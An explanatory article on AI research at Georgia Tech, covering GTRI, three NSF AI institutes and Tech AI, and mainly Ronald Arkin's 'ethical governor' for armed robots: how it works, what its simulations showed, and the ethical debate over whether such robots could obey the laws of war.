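# The Georgia Tech Research Institute and Georgia Tech's academic research on AI and robot ethics

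## GTRI, the academic units and the university's AI programmes

The Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), a public research university in Atlanta, conducts research on artificial intelligence in both the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) and its academic units. GTRI is a non-profit applied research division that works mainly for the US Department of Defense. The academic units are the colleges and schools where professors teach, supervise students and run their own laboratories.

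Georgia Tech's best-known contribution on the subject of military robots is the "ethical governor", a software component that checks a robot's proposed lethal actions and blocks those that break encoded rules. The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed it in a laboratory of the College of Computing, not at GTRI.

### What GTRI is

GTRI opened in 1934 as an engineering experiment station. In fiscal year 2025 it had a workforce of more than 3,000 staff, research faculty and students and won $964 million in new sponsored contracts, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Contracts can pay out over several years, so that figure is not the same as annual income, but GTRI's *Georgia Tech Names Mike Gazarik Director of Georgia Tech Research Institute* (2026) also puts its research at nearly $1 billion a year.

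Most of GTRI's work is in national security, which its leadership calls its primary mission, and the Department of Defense is its largest sponsor. GTRI has its headquarters in Atlanta, a research facility in nearby Cobb County and 15 field offices, several of them in military towns such as Dayton, Quantico and Warner Robins. Its staff build radars, electronic warfare equipment and sensor systems. One recent job was to deliver five prototype sensor upgrades to the Air Force for the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft. The upgrades could help operators scan video for threats more quickly. GTRI also does civilian work, including projects on poultry houses, wastewater treatment and the detection of airborne pathogens in large buildings.

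AI is part of much of this work but has no division or budget line of its own in the annual report. GTRI mentions AI for electronic warfare and logistics, and research on trust and human-centred design when organisations adopt AI. Its scientists also fit military operators with wearable sensors that record brain activity, heart rate and eye movements, to see how people cope with complex systems under stress. The most unusual item is SatisfAI, a card game in which players decide how much control over a real-world task they would give a machine, on a scale with settings such as "No AI", "Assistant" and "Surrogate". GTRI therefore has people thinking about how far to rely on AI, although the ethical governor was not their work.

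GTRI is also a University Affiliated Research Center (UARC), a university organisation with a long-term relationship with the Department of Defense, whose purpose is to maintain particular research capabilities. The department wants continuity because a team that knows how to build a certain kind of radar may take decades to assemble and could break up within a year if its contracts lapsed.

GTRI is part of Georgia Tech but has a different job from the rest of the university. Mike Gazarik, its director since 16 February 2026, is also a senior vice president of Georgia Tech. He took a doctorate in electrical engineering there and later ran NASA's space technology directorate and the engineering side of Ball Aerospace, a defence and space contractor. His interim predecessor described GTRI as "Georgia Tech's applied research unit".

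### Two kinds of faculty, and who signs the contract

GTRI and the colleges differ most clearly in how their researchers earn a living. GTRI's researchers can hold research faculty titles, but sponsored contracts pay for their time, so the work stops if the sponsors stop paying. A tenure-track professor in one of the colleges has a teaching post, can win permanent employment after a probationary period, and has much more freedom to choose what to study. Professors still need outside money to pay graduate students and buy equipment, but they seek it for research they have chosen.

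The colleges are also responsible for teaching. Air Force, Navy and Space Force officers in GTRI's graduate programme for military personnel do part-time research in GTRI's laboratories but earn their master's degrees from Georgia Tech.

Both GTRI and Georgia Tech's colleges do defence-funded research, and the paperwork can make it hard to see who did what. A government agency that funds a professor's project normally signs the contract with a legal entity that can take on the obligations, receive the payments and account for them, rather than with the professor or the laboratory. At Georgia Tech that entity can be the Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which acts as contractor for sponsored research, while the professor directs the work in their own laboratory.

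Arkin's Army contract took this form. "Georgia Tech defence research" may mean work by GTRI, the university's big defence laboratory, or by a professor with a few students. A reader who finds "Georgia Tech Research Corporation" on an Army document could easily assume that GTRI did the work, because the two names differ by a single word. It is safer to check which unit employs the principal investigator, the researcher who answers for the project.

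### The three NSF institutes

Much of the campus AI research that gets public attention is civilian. Its main sponsor is the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic science, which supports it through multi-university AI institutes that typically receive about $20 million each over five years. Georgia Tech (2021) counted 18 of these institutes nationwide at the end of 2021, with $360 million in total. Three are based at Georgia Tech, and all three began with awards made that year.

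AI4OPT, the AI Institute for Advances in Optimization, is the most mathematical. Optimisation means finding the best choice among a vast number of permitted ones, such as which power stations to run tonight so that electricity costs as little as possible and no line overloads. Standard methods can find very good answers, but they may take too long when conditions change by the minute. One of the institute's two research programmes tries to avoid this delay by "learning to optimize". Researchers train a model on many examples of the same kind of problem so that it can respond to a new one in milliseconds. The other programme uses optimisation to make AI training more efficient and reliable. Two further groups apply the results to energy systems and to supply chains and manufacturing.

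Pascal Van Hentenryck, a professor of industrial and systems engineering, has led AI4OPT from the start, when Georgia Tech announced a five-year, $20 million grant. Tang (2026), in *NSF Awards $20M to USC and Collaborators to Renew AI Institute*, reports that NSF has renewed the institute through 2031 with another $20 million. The University of Southern California (USC) receives $5.6 million, and the rest supports Georgia Tech, which remains the lead institution, and the University of California, Berkeley. The first phase produced more than 250 publications and 12 technology transfers. In mid-November 2026 the members met in Atlanta to set goals for one, three and five years ahead. AI4OPT gave the same $20 million figure in its account of the meeting.

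AI-ALOE, the AI Institute for Adult Learning and Online Education, builds teaching tools for adults who are retraining or studying online. Its first award went to the Georgia Research Alliance, a non-profit that supports university research in the state, so the award did not formally belong to Georgia Tech. The institute now has its headquarters at Georgia Tech, and Ashok Goel, a professor in the School of Interactive Computing, leads it. Its second phase has $18.4 million in National Science Foundation funding through 2031 (Johnson, 2026, *$18.4M NSF Renewal Expands AI-ALOE's Mission*).

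In those years the institute plans to study "adaptive expertise", the ability to apply a skill learned in one setting to another. To see how people learn, it will gather data from its own AI tools and from colleges' course and student record systems. Its tools have already reached more than 50,000 learners in over 500 courses, including courses in Georgia's technical colleges. Johnson says AI-ALOE expects to reach as many as 370,000 by the end of the second phase. That would require more than six times as many new learners in the next five years as in the last five, which seems ambitious for an institute slightly smaller than AI4OPT, though AI tools can spread quickly once a college system adopts them.

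The third institute, AI-CARING, does the research closest to the ethical questions in the rest of this subject. It develops AI systems to help older people continue living at home, especially those with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking. According to AI-CARING's *Research Projects*, about 20 per cent of Americans over 65 have this diagnosis, and a third of them develop dementia within five years. People with mild cognitive impairment do not qualify for subsidised care facilities, so relatives often look after them.

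An assistant for someone in that position must learn the person's habits over years and notice when they change. It must also coordinate with family members, nurses and other devices, whose requirements may differ. And the person has to be able to trust it to the right degree. The civilian-funded research therefore includes one strand that models trust and social norms, and another that looks for the ethical problems that arise when older adults use such assistants at home.

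Sonia Chernova, also of the School of Interactive Computing, led the team that won the award, worth $20 million over five years according to Georgia Tech's *New AI Institute Builds Tech to Support Aging*. Google's *Partnering with the NSF on a research institute for AI* lists Carnegie Mellon, Oregon State and the University of Massachusetts Lowell among the university's partners.

AI-CARING's present status is unclear. Georgia Tech expected the original work to run "into 2026". The other two institutes announced renewals in September and October 2026, but by early December no notice of a renewal, extension or closure had been found for AI-CARING. Georgia Tech still describes it in the present tense among its NSF institutes, but this is weak evidence that it is still running, since universities are slow to take down web pages. The lack of a notice does not show that it has closed either, because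 federal grants often get extra time to spend remaining funds.

These awards are large for academic computer science but small for GTRI, whose new contracts in fiscal 2025 averaged about $18.5 million a week, roughly the value of AI-ALOE's entire second phase. Most of GTRI's contracts are not for AI, and the comparison doesn't measure quality. But it may help explain why a university might want the two sides to work together, and why GTRI can manage well without NSF funding.

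### Did the institutes bring GTRI in?

In 2021 the university said that the NSF awards would "expand and complement" the AI research at GTRI. Five years later, there is little evidence of this. AI-ALOE's list of partners for its second phase has well over a dozen universities, companies and training organisations. It includes another Georgia Tech unit, the AI Manufacturing Facility, but not GTRI. At AI4OPT, Van Hentenryck and the four people who lead the research and application groups are all professors at Georgia Tech, USC or Berkeley. AI-CARING's descriptions of its research do not mention GTRI.

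The pattern also holds at a fourth institute, ACTION, which has its headquarters at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and uses AI to defend critical computer systems against attack. Georgia Tech names two representatives, Xiaoming Huo and Wenke Lee, and both are professors in the academic units, even though cybersecurity is one of GTRI's specialities.

No GTRI employee or project has turned up in any of the three institutes, though leaders and partner lists are not complete staff rosters, and a GTRI engineer may well be working on one of these projects in a less senior role. The word "expand" therefore looks hard to justify. "Complement" is easier to defend if it means only that the subjects are close. GTRI and AI4OPT both work on AI for logistics, and GTRI and AI-CARING both study trust in AI. But GTRI's annual report describes this work without mentioning the institutes, and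 working on similar problems does not amount to collaboration. GTRI and academic faculty do have joint AI projects, but these have come about through other channels, chiefly GTRI's internal research funding.

### From the AI Hub to Tech AI

The university has also tried to coordinate its AI work centrally. In 2023 it formed the AI Hub, a network of more than 1,000 faculty and students doing AI research across the university. In May 2024 Georgia Tech put Van Hentenryck in charge of it, alongside his post at AI4OPT. He wanted the Hub to copy AI4OPT's programmes for industrial partners and workforce training on a larger scale, and to focus on AI that people can trust. About GTRI, the announcement said only that the Hub's collaborations "could include" partnerships with it.

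Tech AI replaced the Hub in March 2025, with the same director and a more commercial purpose. Its four pillars were applied research, industry partnerships, AI engineering and workforce development, and Georgia Tech listed national security among the fields it would serve. According to the launch notice, Tech AI would use the NSF institutes and the university's interdisciplinary research institutes. The notice left out GTRI, which is odd, because Tech AI was meant to do applied work on national security and the university has a billion-dollar division for that work.

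Tech AI is now the umbrella organisation for AI4OPT, AI-CARING and AI-ALOE, and coordinates their research, teaching and dealings with industry. It also develops AI systems for outside clients. A company or government agency brings a problem, Tech AI finds the right researchers and engineers, and together they build, test and install a system. In November 2026, for example, Georgia Tech reported that Tech AI was working with the firm Velastegui Ventures on software that lets employees search their organisation's documents by asking questions in ordinary language. In the same notice, Georgia Tech called Tech AI "the applied AI initiative" within a wider programme, so it no longer represents all of the campus's AI work, as the Hub did.

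Georgia Tech's *About Tech AI* now lists GTRI among the parts of the university whose capabilities Tech AI draws on, along with the colleges, the AI institutes and the computing infrastructure. This goes further than the "could include" of 2024. However, the page is meant to attract clients, so it describes what the university can offer them, and it names no shared project, budget or member of staff. Tech AI's work also increasingly overlaps with GTRI's, since both now engineer working systems to solve sponsors' problems and both offer to do so for national security. That gives them more reason to cooperate than the Hub and GTRI had, and some reason to compete.

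## The ethical governor: how it works and what was shown

Arkin and a few students built the ethical governor in the Mobile Robot Laboratory of the College of Computing, under contract W911NF-06-1-0252 from the US Army Research Office. Georgia Tech's *Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD* (2006) put the award at $290,000 over three years. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), also described a three-year project, but its cover form gives an end date of 30 November 2006. That date can't be right, because the team was still collecting data in October 2007 and the report is dated September 2009. The contract must have run from July 2006 into 2009.

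Arkin spent a tenth of his time on the project, three graduate students spent half of theirs, and one undergraduate helped. The report lists no GTRI staff, although one of the students, Alan Wagner, later worked there.

The Army paid for a survey of opinion on lethal robots and for an "artificial conscience" that would hold an armed robot to the rules of war. The governor is the part of that conscience that makes the final check before a weapon fires. Arkin hoped such robots might eventually behave better than human soldiers, which critics dispute.

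### The rules it enforces

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the rules on conduct in armed conflict, including the Geneva Conventions. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when its forces may or must use force in a given mission.

Arkin's *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2014) sets out the principles that a robot would have to represent. Discrimination means distinguishing lawful military targets from civilians and other protected people. Military necessity limits attacks to targets that the law does not protect and whose loss would bring a military advantage. Proportionality requires that the expected harm to civilians and their property not be excessive relative to that advantage.

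Some of these rules are much easier to program than others. A ban on attacking hospitals is simple once the robot has the hospital's location. Proportionality is harder because it involves weighing deaths against military gain, and the law doesn't specify how many deaths a given gain justifies.

The governor stores each rule as a "constraint", which is either a prohibition on lethal force or an obligation to use it. Long-term memory holds prohibitions from the laws of war, which apply to every mission. Changing them requires special permission from two people. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which can include prohibitions and obligations. Every constraint has a logical form that the software can test and a plain-language description so that the operator can read why the robot did or did not fire.

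Let P be the set of all responses the robot could make, and U the subset of responses in P that are both lethal and unethical. The design requires that every response ρ the robot carries out satisfy ρ ∉ U. If the robot's controller produces a response in U, the governor replaces it with the null response, ø, and the robot does not fire.

The condition is only as good as the software's ability to identify what belongs in U, which depends on the encoded rules and the sensor data. A robot that mistook a farmer for a soldier could pass every check and still kill a civilian.

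### From proposed attack to permission

The ethical governor sits between the controller, which proposes actions, and the machinery that carries them out. Its name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits. The ethical governor can allow an attack only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a human has accepted responsibility.

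When the controller proposes an attack, a process called evidential reasoning turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements. For example, it may establish that the target is inside a "kill zone", an area where the mission allows attacks, or that it is close to a medical facility. The software repeats this process for each proposed action.

One required statement is that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The design relies on the perception system to assign a degree of certainty to each identification, which must reach a threshold set before the mission. Below that threshold, the robot is not allowed to fire, though it could move to get a better look.

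The governor then tests the prohibitions, and the attack can proceed only if none of them applies. For example, the prohibition that protects cultural property has the logical form "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". If both conditions are true, the governor blocks the attack at this step, however valuable the target.

If no prohibition applies, the governor checks whether at least one order obliges the robot to attack. Without such an order, the robot may not attack even a lawful target. This makes the governor stricter than the laws of war, which permit many attacks that they do not require. It is less strict when the commander writes broad orders. One obligation the team used in its tests, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", covers a great many targets.

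In the last step, the software searches over weapons and the positions from which the robot could release them. This search is meant to follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to actively try to reduce civilian casualties, not merely to avoid intending them. The software begins with the most effective weapon. For each release position that would destroy the target, it tests the prohibitions again and estimates the casualties and structural damage, which the team together called "carnage". It keeps the position with the lowest carnage. If even that is too high for the importance of the target, it moves to a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, it refuses the attack.

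As written, this search stops at the first weapon that passes. It finds the least harmful position for the strongest acceptable weapon but does not check whether a weaker one would kill fewer civilians, so it does not necessarily reduce civilian casualties as far as possible.

When an attack fails any of these tests, the governor suppresses it, and the robot normally carries on with its mission. The system reports which constraint was responsible to the robot's planning software and the human commander. If an enemy has surrendered or been wounded, a separate branch of the algorithm tells the robot to call friendly forces to take a prisoner. But in 2014 Arkin still listed recognizing such enemies as an open research question, so robots could not yet reliably detect when this instruction applied.

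### The cemetery and the convoy

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. The robot was a simulated drone on a hunter-killer mission. Its controller proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so the governor was the only restraint.

The first scenario drew on a September 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The drone finds enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery, inside a kill zone. It identifies them with confidence, and the controller proposes an attack. The team had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the governor's evidence includes the statement that the target is close to one. This triggers the prohibition on attacking near cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack and reports why.

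The governor reached the same decision as the human commanders, but because its designers had already programmed it with a definition of a cemetery and a rule for treating one. The prohibition that stopped the attack does not refer to mourners or a funeral, so it would not have applied if the same people had gathered in an unmarked field.

In the second, harder scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack at the start, and the order to engage convoys supplies the obligation to attack. The decision then depends on proportionality, which the prototype assesses using a table of military necessity against collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property).

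| Military necessity of the target | Highest collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The search rejects a position from which the blast would damage the hospital, which the laws of war protect. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, because so many deaths would be out of proportion to the target. Eventually it finds a release point for a GBU-12, a 500-pound guided bomb, that spares both buildings. The governor permits the attack, although the blast may still kill the people in the taxi.

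The team was inconsistent about how important this convoy was. It rated the necessity of the mission's targets at 2 out of 5, which it called "relatively low", but described it as "moderate" when it explained the attack. A rating of 3 would have allowed medium damage, but the inconsistency probably did not change this result, because the team judged the expected casualties to be low. The table does not define "low" as a number of deaths, so a reader can't check that judgement.

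The choice of weapon is also debatable. The team gave the bomb a 90 per cent chance of success against a small convoy and assumed it could harm civilians within 2,000 feet. The drone also carried four Hellfire missiles, with a 20 per cent chance of success and a radius of 20 feet. A missile might well have spared the taxi, but it would have been much more likely to miss the convoy. A human commander could reasonably choose either weapon, but the search did not compare them because the bomb had already passed its checks.

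These weapon figures and the entries in the table were all hypothetical. The simulations show that the logic runs, that a single prohibition can stop an attack, and that the search can move a bomb away from a hospital. The team did not measure how many unlawful attacks the governor would allow or how many lawful ones it would block, and did not compare it with human soldiers facing the same choices.

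More importantly, the simulator identified who and what was on the ground, which is the hardest part of the problem. The team said openly that it was assuming accurate discrimination. In a later overview, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) conceded that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They believed that better sensors, faster processing and data from many vantage points would eventually let robots exceed human performance. They may be right, but the governor's tests provide no evidence for this forecast about perception.

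### Who takes responsibility

The governor will not permit an attack unless a human has accepted responsibility, and a companion program, the responsibility advisor, is supposed to secure that acceptance. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, described a procedure with five steps:

1. The operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and the system checks that they have authority to run the mission.
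2. They choose a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The system presents each obligation to use force in plain language, along with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept them one at a time.
4. The operator does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since their training.
5. They type their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

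The operator can also override the governor. One person can stop an attack at once, but ordering an attack that the governor has forbidden takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read and acknowledge each rule they may be breaking. After the override, the system would notify military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues did not recommend the override that permits an attack and thought it might be wise to leave it out, so that the system could err only on the side of not firing.

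They tested the advisor on only two missions, with an experimenter posing as a new user. One was the cemetery case, and the other was based on video of an Apache helicopter crew who killed a wounded man on instructions. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times. They left it to later experiments to test whether an operator under pressure would read them or click through them, as most people do with software licences.

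### A variable called guilt

The governor acts before an attack, while another component, the ethical adaptor, acts afterwards if the damage is worse than predicted. The adaptor keeps a running score, which the team called "guilt", that restricts which weapons the robot may use. Arkin and colleagues noted that the robot doesn't feel anything.

After each attack the robot compares the damage it observes with the governor's estimate. If the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the score goes up. In one simulation an unmanned helicopter drops a guided bomb and expects no civilian harm, but the blast kills two civilians and badly damages a building. Each civilian death carries a weight of 1, civilian casualties beyond the permitted level a weight of 50, and excess structural damage a weight of 25. The mission is of medium importance, so the software multiplies the total by 0.75:

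0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

That is enough to disable the bombs for the rest of the mission. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfire missiles, again kills more civilians than predicted, and reaches the maximum score of 100. All its weapons then shut down until an operator overrides the adaptor or the helicopter returns for a review. It can still fly reconnaissance.

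Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that the weights were arbitrary, but they still embody moral choices. A single friendly casualty has infinite weight and disarms the robot immediately. A more important mission produces less guilt for the same deaths. Deaths that the governor predicted add nothing through this self-assessment, so the loss of the taxi's occupants in the convoy scenario would have left the score at zero. The adaptor implements a narrow version of guilt that penalises bad predictions, which is useful in a machine that relies on them.

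### What people thought of lethal robots

For the survey half of the contract, Moshkina and Arkin collected 430 usable responses online, which they reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007). Of the respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap, and 116 counted as the general public. The survey compared a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's direct control and an autonomous robot that could decide for itself to use lethal force.

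Respondents were less accepting when humans had less control. Across six roles, from reconnaissance to direct combat, an average of 85 per cent accepted the soldier, 73 per cent the controlled robot and 51 per cent the autonomous one. When the questions mentioned taking human life, the figures dropped to 68, 56 and 33 per cent. Acceptance also varied widely by role, with 85 per cent willing to accept an autonomous robot for reconnaissance but only 30 per cent for crowd control.

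Two-thirds of survey respondents wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59 per cent thought a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order, which is roughly what the governor does. About half thought guilt would be a useful emotion in a military robot. If an autonomous robot killed someone in error, 77 per cent would hold senior military authorities significantly responsible, and 71 per cent would hold the robot's designer significantly responsible. According to Arkin's summary for the Army, 69 per cent expected robots to make wars easier to start.

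These percentages shouldn't be read as public opinion. Respondents chose to take part, more than half were roboticists, and only 11 per cent were women. Direct emails to 268 legislators in Georgia and Oregon brought 13 replies. Many people who quit the survey did so at the questions about lethal roles, and Moshkina and Arkin suspected that the subject made them uncomfortable. If so, the survey may overstate how acceptable robots in those roles were. Acceptance fell as control passed to the machine, and this finding is more convincing because it appears in all four groups.

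### From the battlefield to the clinic

In August 2014, five years after the final report, the governor had still run only in simulation. At an event held by the defence industry association NDIA, Arkin described the architecture as a proof of concept that had succeeded in simulated missions. He also said that reducing ethical violations was not yet among the military's reasons for wanting robots. Besides detecting surrender, his list of unsolved problems included automatic discrimination under battlefield conditions and assessing military necessity in the field, both of which the 2009 design takes as inputs.

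By then Arkin was adapting the governor for health care, with money from the National Science Foundation. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the facial muscles, so patients look blank whatever they feel. Caregivers may misread them, and the relationship suffers. Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, proposed a robot that would watch a therapy session and step in when someone's dignity was at risk. They based its software explicitly on the military governor.

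The new version keeps the evidential reasoning but reverses the governor's job. In the military design, the governor can stop an action the robot proposes. In the clinic, it determines when the robot should interrupt a conversation between two people. Six if-then rules therefore replace the constraints. Four respond to a patient who yells, swears, interrupts or goes very quiet. The other two respond to a patient leaving their seat early and to a threat to anyone's safety. For yelling, the system measures the patient's normal volume in the first few minutes and reacts if the voice stays well above it.

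These conditions are far easier to detect than whether someone is a fighter or a civilian. A microphone can measure volume, and a pressure sensor can tell whether a seat is empty. But the conditions are only rough proxies for the problem they are meant to detect. A patient may have good reason to raise their voice or walk out, and a robot that intervenes whenever they do could damage the dignity it is meant to protect.

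Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* explains that the team sought the views of its intended users on this version. They showed people aged 60 or over videos of the robot's interventions, asked whether its responses were appropriate, and used the answers to look for improvements to the rules. The interviews tested how the robot's behaviour looked to an observer, but could not establish whether it would help a patient and a caregiver get on better.

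## Could armed robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

Arkin built the governor because he believed that armed robots could eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers do. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, published in 2010, defends that belief with an argument that comes down to five premises:

1. Soldiers violate the laws of war, partly out of fear, anger and the instinct to protect themselves.
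2. Robots need not have these motives.
3. Machines will eventually distinguish lawful targets from civilians at least as well as soldiers can.
4. Programmers can encode the laws of war as constraints on what a robot may do.
5. What matters is the number of violations, so a robot that commits fewer than a soldier is an improvement even if it still commits some.

Arkin was convinced that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers, though he did not expect them to be perfectly ethical. But in the same article, he called his work very preliminary and said it was too early to tell whether it would succeed.

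### Why soldiers commit violations

Arkin's main evidence is a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating non-combatants by needlessly hitting or kicking them or damaging property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of the troops would have treated all non-combatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels.

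These figures are good evidence that soldiers misbehave and that anger is connected to it. They are weaker evidence about unlawful killing, which is what an armed robot would have to reduce, because most of the questions were about attitudes and the 10 per cent includes people who had only damaged property.

Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, accepts in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that soldiers sometimes behave unethically but denies that machines would therefore do better. Sharkey would rather find out where soldiers' moral reasoning fails, then train them better and hold them accountable. Arkin thinks it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war in combat, even after training. More than a quarter of the troops in the survey had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do, despite having received ethics training.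 This finding could support Arkin's view, but it could equally be an argument for better training.

Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes includes anger and revenge, but also unclear orders, pressure for a high body count, and the deliberate killing of civilians to punish a population or gain a strategic advantage. These other causes lie with commanders and governments. Using robots that feel no anger would not stop a commander who wanted civilians dead and could change the robots' rules.

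### What a robot gains by having no fear

A soldier who bursts into a room has a fraction of a second to decide whether the person inside is a threat, and he may be killed if he hesitates. A robot could wait, because its commander can replace it if it is destroyed. Fleischman opposes building such robots in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, but he accepts this point and also accepts that a robot would not take revenge for a dead comrade.

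However, a remotely controlled robot would have much the same advantage, and a human would still decide when to fire. Arkin replies that remote operators commit abuses too, and that killing from thousands of miles away can numb them to what they are doing. He may be right, but the software would still have to show better judgement than an operator who is in no danger, which is much harder than outperforming a frightened infantryman.

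Emotions can also hold people back. Arkin cites a Second World War study of 400 American soldiers in which only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since questioned the study. Arkin uses it to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters, but it also suggests that many people are reluctant to kill. A robot would have no reluctance unless someone programmed an equivalent.

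In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Arkin and Fleischman draw opposite lessons from the disaster. Arkin attributes the crew's mistake partly to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect, a weakness robots need not share. Fleischman stresses the ship's software, which had given the airliner a label that a landing fighter had carried within the previous hour. Nobody on the Vincennes was willing to question the system's apparent identification of the airliner as an attacking fighter. Both explanations can be true, and together they suggest that removing the crew would have removed only one source of error.

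### Recognising civilians and surrender

Sharkey's best-known objection concerns discrimination between civilians and combatants. He argues that cameras and infrared sensors may show that something is a human being, but not much else. Programmers also lack a definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, because the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant. Sharkey's example is the Israeli Harpy, a weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks whether the radar is friendly and dives on it if it isn't. The Harpy can't tell whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft station or sits on the roof of a school.

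The philosopher Robert Sparrow adds that a good view of a target may not show whether it is a lawful one. He points out in *Robots and respect* (2016) that in some places men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and that children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. In *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report against such weapons, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch also doubted that robots could reliably distinguish civilians from combatants.

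Surrender is harder still for a robot to recognise. Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty seconds to comply* that the robot would have to recognise what people intend as well as what they are doing. Soldiers who surrender must intend to stop fighting, to let the enemy see this, and to make it unreasonable for the enemy to miss it. The signals vary between countries and types of unit, and some troops fake surrender, which is a war crime. If a robot accepted every raised hand, enemies could surrender whenever it approached and resume fighting when it left, but if it rejected doubtful cases, it would kill people who had really given up.

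Sparrow thinks the problem can be solved in principle, because if humans can recognise surrender, a sufficiently sophisticated machine could too. The objections about perception are therefore predictions, and some now look too pessimistic. In 2012 Sharkey thought that limited discrimination in narrow circumstances might arrive within fifty years. In 2016 Sparrow wrote that existing systems already reliably distinguished tanks, warships and aircraft from civilian vehicles in suitable settings. People are harder to classify than tanks, and real performance has sometimes been poor. Tech Brew reports that in US military testing as of 2024, the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against about 84 per cent for human analysts. Those results are too old to show how the two compare now.

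Arkin replies that robots need only match human soldiers, who also misidentify people, and that armies could confine the robots to places where lawful targets are easier to identify. Sparrow finds the second argument persuasive for submarine warfare, air combat and attacks on air defences, where there are few civilians to confuse with the target. He still worries about ships and crews too badly damaged to fight, because the law protects them and a sensor may not detect the difference.

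But restricting robots in this way gives up much of what Arkin hoped to gain. The abuses in the Surgeon General's survey happened among civilians in Iraq, and there are no civilians to mistreat in a submarine battle. Robots are most likely to distinguish combatants from civilians reliably where soldiers have the fewest opportunities to commit the crimes that worried Arkin. To prevent those crimes, robots would have to work in towns, against fighters without uniforms, and Sparrow thought they were unlikely to be used ethically there for the foreseeable future.

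### Putting the law into code

Even with perfect sensors, the software would still have to apply the law. Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that cause the least harm, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. If 200 children are in a school near the target, the right bomb might kill 50 of them instead of all 200, but this doesn't show that the attack is justified.

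The governor addresses the hard problem with a table that matches military necessity to permitted damage. But a person must supply the necessity rating, which requires most of the difficult judgement. Sparrow listed what the rating should reflect, including other ways of achieving the same objective, the chance that the target will reappear and the enemy's likely response. He thought a computer would need something like human-level general intelligence to weigh these factors.

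Even deciding who counts as a civilian involves such judgements. Under Red Cross guidance, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Their act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. A villager who shoots at a soldier may not meet the last condition if he is defending his family from an unlawful attack. A programmer can write down all three conditions, but the software would have to work out causes and motives from a video feed.

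Fleischman, a computer scientist at Villanova University, doubts that any team could build such software reliably. He compares the ethical governor with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile shield nicknamed "Star Wars". The software engineer David Parnas withdrew from that project and criticised it in a series of papers. Large programs fail in ways their designers don't anticipate, and combat changes too quickly for anyone to describe every relevant situation in advance. Fleischman concludes that an ethical governor is impossible, but his evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that one would be very difficult to build and that nobody should trust it without extensive testing.

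Arkin's ambitions were narrower than this criticism implies. He wanted "bounded morality", enough rules for a particular kind of mission. He listed translating international law into a form machines can use among the "daunting problems" that remained. He also suggested that a human could monitor the robot's reasoning and intervene. Sparrow objects that constant supervision would sacrifice the speed and independence that make autonomy attractive to armies. A robot that calls for help only in doubtful cases must recognise which cases are doubtful, which takes the ethical judgement it was supposed to lack.

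### Objections that better technology would not answer

Better sensors and software could in principle resolve every objection about recognising civilians, detecting surrender and estimating harm, but other objections would apply even to a robot that made no mistakes at these tasks.

One objection concerns who controls the rules. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that the name "governor" is misleading. The governor on a steam engine served its owner, who wanted a steady speed. An ethical governor has to stop an army from carrying out attacks it may want, yet the same army writes the rules of engagement, sets the thresholds and can override a refusal. Matthias believes this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible. That seems too strong, since armies do punish their own soldiers and employ lawyers who advise against attacks. But more accurate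 software would not remove the conflict, and rules written in code are harder for the public to inspect.

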